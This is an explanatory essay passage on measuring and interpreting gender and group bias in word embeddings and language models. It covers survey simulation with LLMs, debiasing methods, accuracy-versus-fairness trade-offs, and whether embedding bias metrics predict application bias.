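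Researchers now also look for these associations inside language models. In *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings*, Kozlowski, Dai and Boutyline (2025) projected the fixed input vectors of 301 words from Google's Gemma 3 models onto 28 axes, such as kind to cruel, and compared the results with a survey of 1,750 Americans. The correlations ranged from 0.3 to 0.7. In *Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models*, Kozlowski and Boutyline (2026) took vectors from the middle of two Llama models after asking about each word. On 32 scales, the correlations ranged from just above 0.3 to above 0.8, and the small model did slightly better than the large one.

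These results match belief well, but the 32 results overlap because three underlying dimensions account for more than 70% of the variation in the words' positions. The first dimension runs roughly from good to bad, so a model that has learned only which words people like will do fairly well on kind–cruel, beautiful–ugly and several other pairs. Neither study compares the models with facts. The Gemma models had also gone through post-training, so their associations may not come from the original text alone.

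Other researchers have a language model answer survey questions as if it were a particular person, instead of using word vectors. In *Answering the persona, not the person*, Suchecki and Florès (2026) simulated 14,000 respondents from the profiles of real people in 28 countries who had taken the European Social Survey. They used Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5-mini, both well behind the best current models. On 15 questions about attitudes, the models' answers correlated at 0.59 and 0.55 with the typical answer for each profile, but only at 0.28 and 0.26 with the real person's answers.

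The second pair of figures looks worse than it is. People's own answers correlated at only 0.44 with the typical answer for their profile, so a model that knew every typical answer exactly could not be expected to score much above 0.44. And if a model has no information about individuals beyond their profiles, its correlation with them should be about

0.59 × 0.44 = 0.26

for Gemini and 0.24 for GPT-5-mini, close to what Suchecki and Florès observed. The models had some idea of what a kind of person thinks and almost none of how one such person differs from another.

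The models also exaggerated the differences between people with different profiles. Differences between profiles accounted for 19% of the variation in people's answers, but in the models' answers they produced variation equal to 62% of the human total for Gemini and 47% for GPT-5-mini. In standard deviations, the differences were 1.8 and 1.6 times as large as the real ones. This resembles the exaggeration in stories about occupations, and it would mislead anyone using a model to find out how much men and women disagree.

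A good overall match can hide such errors. *When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) warns that a single similarity score can look reassuring even when the simulation is poor, and *Necessary for What?* (2026) cites several evaluations in which models came close to overall opinion but misrepresented the differences between groups. *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples* (2026) concludes that researchers have to validate each method of generating answers for each use. A model's training data may also include published results from the survey used to test it, which would make a match less impressive.

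Asking a present-day model to answer as an American of 1950 also risks anachronism. *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?* (2025) reports that fine-tuning such a model on old texts made its prose convincing enough to fool an automated judge, but not human readers. The model may give a housewife of 1950 opinions from later books about the 1950s. Training a model only on texts from the period avoids this, if enough of them survive. But such a model still learns from what people wrote down, which *Chronologic* (2026), a benchmark for models of the past, describes as a biased sample of how people behaved.

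## Whether an accurate association is still a bias

Most nurses are women, so a language model that links nursing with women is consistent with the labour statistics. Researchers disagree about whether that link is still a bias, partly because they define "bias" differently and want to use embeddings for different purposes.

### Remove the association, keep it or control its use

Caliskan and colleagues use "bias" as machine learning does, to mean any prior information, which intelligent action requires. They call a bias "stereotyped" if it comes from parts of human culture that lead to harmful behaviour, and an action "prejudiced" if it relies on such a bias. These definitions do not mention accuracy. The link between women and nursing is accurate, but rejecting a qualified man for a nursing job because of it would still be prejudiced.

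They propose controlling a program's actions and leaving its associations alone. They warn that résumé-screening software could absorb stereotypes from text, and they suggest mathematical rules against discrimination or a separate part of the program with explicit rules of conduct.

In *Man is to Computer Programmer as Woman is to Homemaker?*, Bolukbasi and colleagues propose removing the association itself from embeddings used in products. They imagine someone searching for a computer science student on a university website whose directory has 127 nearly identical student pages. If the search engine used an embedding in which computing words lie closer to "John" than to "Mary", it would rank John's page above Mary's, even if the two pages differed only in the name.

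Their method subtracts the part of a word's vector that lies along a gender axis, then stretches the result back to length 1. The subtraction uses the same formula that removes grammatical gender from such an axis. In the earlier two-dimensional example of projection, "nurse" would move from (0.6, 0.8) to (0, 1), halfway between the masculine and feminine ends. Words that are gendered by definition, such as "queen", keep their gender. Raters judged 19% of the embedding's analogies for "she" and "he" to be stereotypical before the change and 6% after it. Scores on standard tests of word similarity hardly changed.

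Bolukbasi and colleagues concede that gender associations "could capture useful statistics" in some applications, but they recommend neutrality as the default because software can amplify stereotypes. They answer the objection that one should change society rather than its embeddings by saying that less biased software might help society a little.

Kozlowski and colleagues, by contrast, need the associations kept. They use them as data on how people in the past understood class and gender, so an embedding without them would be useless for that purpose. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because a company can neutralise the copy of an embedding in its search engine while historians keep the original.

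A fourth position is that a model that matches the statistics is correct and needs no fixing. But models often fail to match the statistics, as the earlier cases showed. *A Bayesian approach to uncertainty in word embedding bias estimation* (2023) makes this point against people who think such biases are unavoidable and therefore not worth discussing. Even a perfect match would not justify every use of the association.

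### A true rate and a known record

Suppose 900 women and 100 men apply for nursing jobs, and 80% of each group are qualified. Women are then 90% of the qualified applicants. A model that has learned this figure has learned a fact, but the employer needs to know how likely each applicant is to be qualified, which is 80% for men and women alike. A screening program that marks men down because "nurse" lies close to "woman" uses the first figure in place of the second, so it is inaccurate as well as unfair.

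The harder case is a real difference between the groups. Suppose 60% of the women who apply would do the job well, but only 50% of the men. The employer also gives each applicant a practical test, which 80% of good candidates and 20% of the others pass, regardless of sex. For someone who passes,

odds of doing well = odds for the group × (0.8 / 0.2)

| What the employer knows | Woman | Man | Gap |
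|---|---|---|---|
| Sex only | 60% | 50% | 10 points |
| Passed one test | 85.7% | 80% | 5.7 points |
| Passed two independent tests | 96% | 94.1% | 1.9 points |

The more the employer knows about a person, the less the group rate matters. If the record settles the question, as a nursing licence settles whether someone is licensed, the group rate should make no difference. A model that still rated a licensed man lower than a licensed woman would be wrong even in terms of statistical accuracy.

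When the record is imperfect, however, ignoring sex makes predictions slightly less accurate, so the fourth position has some merit. But even a small difference in probability between men and women can have a large effect when an employer ranks people. Among candidates who passed both tests, ranking by the probability of doing well puts every woman above every man. If there are enough such women to fill the jobs, none of the men get one, although 94% of them would have done well.

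### Can an accurate generalisation wrong someone?

The legal scholar Frederick Schauer has defended many decisions based on generalisations, such as a fixed retirement age for airline pilots. The age limit excludes some pilots who fly well, but a flying test would too. In his view, treating people "as individuals" usually means putting them into narrower groups, such as everyone with the same test score. But he sees special reasons for caution about generalisations based on race and sex.

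The philosopher Rima Basu argues that a belief can wrong a person even when good evidence supports it. In one of Basu's examples, a waiter predicts from accurate averages that a Black diner will leave a small tip, and the diner does. The diner can still object to being seen that way. Critics reply that this view would require people to ignore evidence. Some philosophers take the middle position that a belief needs stronger evidence if it could harm someone.

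It is unclear whether a language model has beliefs in the sense that Basu's argument requires. The case against acting on group rates does not depend on that, and it is stronger for a widely used model than for a single employer. A man rejected by one hospital can apply to another that weighs the evidence differently. If every hospital uses the same model, he will face the same small disadvantage at each one. That could discourage men from training as nurses and so help keep the generalisation true, as with girls and engineering.

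### The harm in ignoring differences

Treating everyone identically can also be a mistake. *Fairness through Difference Awareness* (Wang, Phan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of an American clothing store that bans headwear. The law may require the store to allow a hijab but not a baseball cap, and a model that ignored religion would get this wrong. The paper also cites medical research in which models that ignored race were worse at correcting racial disparities.

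They reviewed 37 tests of fairness for language models and found that 32 reward a model for treating groups the same. Their own test has 16,000 multiple-choice questions, and the right answer distinguishes between two groups in only half of them. Two 2024 models, GPT-4o and Gemma-2 9b, had nearly perfect scores on the older tests but rarely scored above 0.75 on either of the new test's two measures, where guessing gives 0.33. More capable models were better at avoiding unwarranted distinctions but no better at recognising real differences.

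Telling the models to be unbiased usually made them worse at recognising differences. After such an instruction, a model that had correctly answered that women were overrepresented in an occupation would wrongly answer that neither sex was, which benefits nobody.

Half of the questions are about facts and half about values, such as whether employers should make a greater effort to recruit Black management analysts. A low score on the values questions may reflect a different view of affirmative action rather than an inability to see differences. Wang and colleagues accept this and advise against averaging the scores.

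*Do LLMs Really Lack Difference Awareness?* (2026) offers a more hopeful explanation of the errors, which is that models can recognise the relevant differences but fall back on equal treatment when they have to identify a difference and decide what follows from it in one step. Asking for the two steps separately improved the results across four tests and ten models.

Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *FACT-OR-FAIR*, separate facts from fairness in another way. They asked models which group ranked highest or lowest on 19 American statistics, such as poverty and crime rates. They then asked about situations involving individuals. In one, a security guard must choose which of four people is least likely to have been shoplifting, knowing only their names, ages, sex and race. On these questions, a model scores well if it picks each group equally often.

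They prove that accuracy and evenness limit each other. If a model answers a share a of questions with k options correctly, the evenness of its answers, on a scale from 0 to 1, can be at most

−[a log a + (1 − a) log((1 − a)/(k − 1))] / log k

When a model chooses between two options and gets 90% right, the limit is 0.47. But the limit applies within a single set of answers, so a model can still be accurate about rates and even-handed about individuals. On gender, GPT-4o answered 95.6% of the factual questions correctly and scored 98.4 out of 100 for fairness in the situations. On race, it was just as even-handed but much less accurate, answering 54.6% of the factual questions correctly.

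The expectation that the guard should choose at random is moral rather than statistical. A high crime rate in a group does not make every member likelier to commit a crime, as Huang and colleagues point out, but a guard who had to guess would still do slightly better by using an accurate rate. The best answer is probably that nobody can tell from such a description. When the researchers put the real statistics into the prompt, the models chose the group with the relevant rate 61% to 70% of the time for sex (chance is 50%) and 41% to 53% of the time for race (chance is 25%).

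### Why an embedding score may not predict behaviour

Suppose a program rates applicants from two numbers in a word vector, one reflecting gender and the other skill:

rating = a × gender + b × skill

The gender association has no effect on the rating if training sets a to zero, and a large effect if a is large. The WEAT score is the same in both cases because it depends only on the vectors.

Goldfarb-Tarrant, Marchant and colleagues (2020), in *Intrinsic Bias Metrics Do Not Correlate with Application Bias*, tested whether WEAT scores predict bias in programs that use the embeddings. They made embeddings more or less biased by removing sentences from the training text or by moving the finished vectors, then built programs on each version. Some programs worked out whom a pronoun refers to, and others detected hate speech in English or Spanish. WEAT scores did not correlate consistently with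 the programs' bias across the experiments, and some correlations were negative.

They advise developers to test the finished program, though they still recommend WEAT for describing human texts. They also cite Gonen and Goldberg's finding that subtracting a gender axis leaves words with much the same neighbours. "Nurse" may no longer be closer to "she" than to "he", but if it still lies near "receptionist" and "librarian", a program could learn the stereotype from those words.

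Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, suspected that the comparison was unfair because the WEAT lists covered subjects such as mathematics and art, while the pronoun test covered jobs such as physician and secretary. They repeated the work with 45 embeddings and added word lists drawn from each test. The table shows the range of correlations for gender.

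| Words used for WEAT | Pronoun test | Hate-speech test |
|---|---|---|
| Standard lists | −0.22 to 0.11 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Lists drawn from the test | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.14 to 0.33 |

With matching words, WEAT predicts the pronoun errors well but is still a poor predictor for hate speech, perhaps because a hateful word does not always make a hateful message. The high correlations show that moving the job words in the embeddings changes how a program treats those jobs. But Katô and Miyao had used expanded versions of the same word lists to alter the embeddings, and the link might be weaker for embeddings that differ for ordinary reasons, such as their training text. Even when WEAT was zero, the program's accuracy score was about 0.1 higher, on a scale from 0 to 1, for sentences that fitted the stereotype.

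Mismatched measures are also a problem for language models. *Choose Your Lenses* (2022) reports that a strong link between an internal measure of gender bias and a model's behaviour disappeared (r² = 0.025) when the two were measured on different sets of sentences. In *Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* (2021), a variant of WEAT correlated strongly with bias in guessing people's occupations from their biographies, and other measures correlated less strongly, but the comparison covered only five models.

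The strongest correlations come from *Bias after Prompting* (Sivakumar, Mackraz and colleagues, 2025), which measured how much more often a model linked an occupation with "he" than with "she", first from its next-word probabilities and then from its answers to a prompt. Across 40 occupations, the two measurements correlated at 0.94 or more in every model. But next-word probabilities are already a kind of behaviour, unlike distances between vectors, and both measurements used the same sentences. The correlation also compares occupations within one model, so it cannot show whether a model with stronger associations behaves worse than another. In the largest model, Llama 3 70B, prompting cut the average bias from 22% to 10%, but the correlation stayed high because the same occupations still leaned the same way.

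*Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (Abdullah X, 2026) compared associations with decisions in eight newer models, using Chilean surnames. When the models divided 100 points between high-status and lower-status backgrounds, they gave high status 6 to 62 more points for elite surnames than for common ones. The same models then rated applicants for university places, jobs, fellowships and legal aid, using files that were identical apart from the name. In five models, the effect of an elite surname was reliably smaller than a tenth of a standard deviation, and the other three showed no consistent advantage. Gemini 3.6 Flash had the strongest association, but surnames had almost no effect on its decisions.

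Association and effect correlated at 0.20 across the eight models, but with so few models the 95% interval runs from about −0.59 to 0.79. The near-zero effects are much better evidence than this correlation. However, the files contained four kinds of relevant evidence, and the nursing example suggests that group associations matter least when such evidence is plentiful. The same models might rely more on a surname if the file contained little else.

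One experiment suggests that associations inside a model can affect decisions. Arzaghi, Dehghanpour Farashah and colleagues (2025), in *Let's Unlearn Stereotypes Before Decision-Making*, asked three open models questions such as who often has difficulty repaying a loan, and retrained them to give "women" and "men" equal probabilities as answers. They then used the models to predict creditworthiness, employment and income. Differences in how the predictions treated men and women shrank in most settings. This is better evidence of causation than a correlation would be, although the retraining may have changed more than these associations.

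The method aims for equal probabilities regardless of the repayment figures. One of its measures of success, demographic parity, requires favourable predictions for equal shares of men and women. If a larger share of men than women in the data have high incomes, a program that predicted every income correctly would fail this test. Arzaghi and colleagues also measured error rates, and a perfect predictor would pass that test.

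### Choosing a benchmark for each use

If someone asks what percentage of nurses are women, the answer should match the official figure for the relevant country and year. An answer of 50% is wrong, even if it sounds fair. Wang and colleagues suggest letting models look up documents to answer such questions, which would also keep the figures current.

A story has no correct answer, because a single fictional nurse can be of either sex. *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle* uses labour statistics to show how a large set of stories departs from the workforce, but a writer may not want characters who match the American workforce of 2025. Wang and colleagues regard open-ended tasks like this as underspecified, since the prompt does not specify whether the output should reflect the world as it is or as it should be. The user can say which they want, but without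 instructions, a model that makes every chef a woman fails by either standard, because the actual workforce includes both men and women, and an ideal one with equal numbers would too.

The correct translation of a sentence often depends on a fact the sentence leaves out. The Turkish "o bir hemşire" can mean either "he is a nurse" or "she is a nurse". If 90% of the nurses in the texts a program translates were women, always choosing "she" would be right 90% of the time but wrong about every man. Choosing "she" at random 90% of the time would be right only 0.9² + 0.1² = 82% of the time, and it would also be wrong about some women. The program can avoid guessing by offering both versions, and if an earlier sentence gives the nurse's sex, it should use that instead of any statistic.

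A program that screens job applicants can match the workforce's sex ratio and still choose unfairly, so that ratio is the wrong benchmark. If 900 women and 100 men applied for 100 nursing jobs, the program could match a workforce that is 90% women by choosing the 90 best women and the ten worst men. A better test is to submit the same application twice, changing only the applicant's sex, and compare the scores. This test still misses some unfairness, because applications can differ between the sexes in other ways. For example, more women than men take career breaks to raise children, so an employer whose software marks applicants down for such breaks should check whether the breaks predict worse work.
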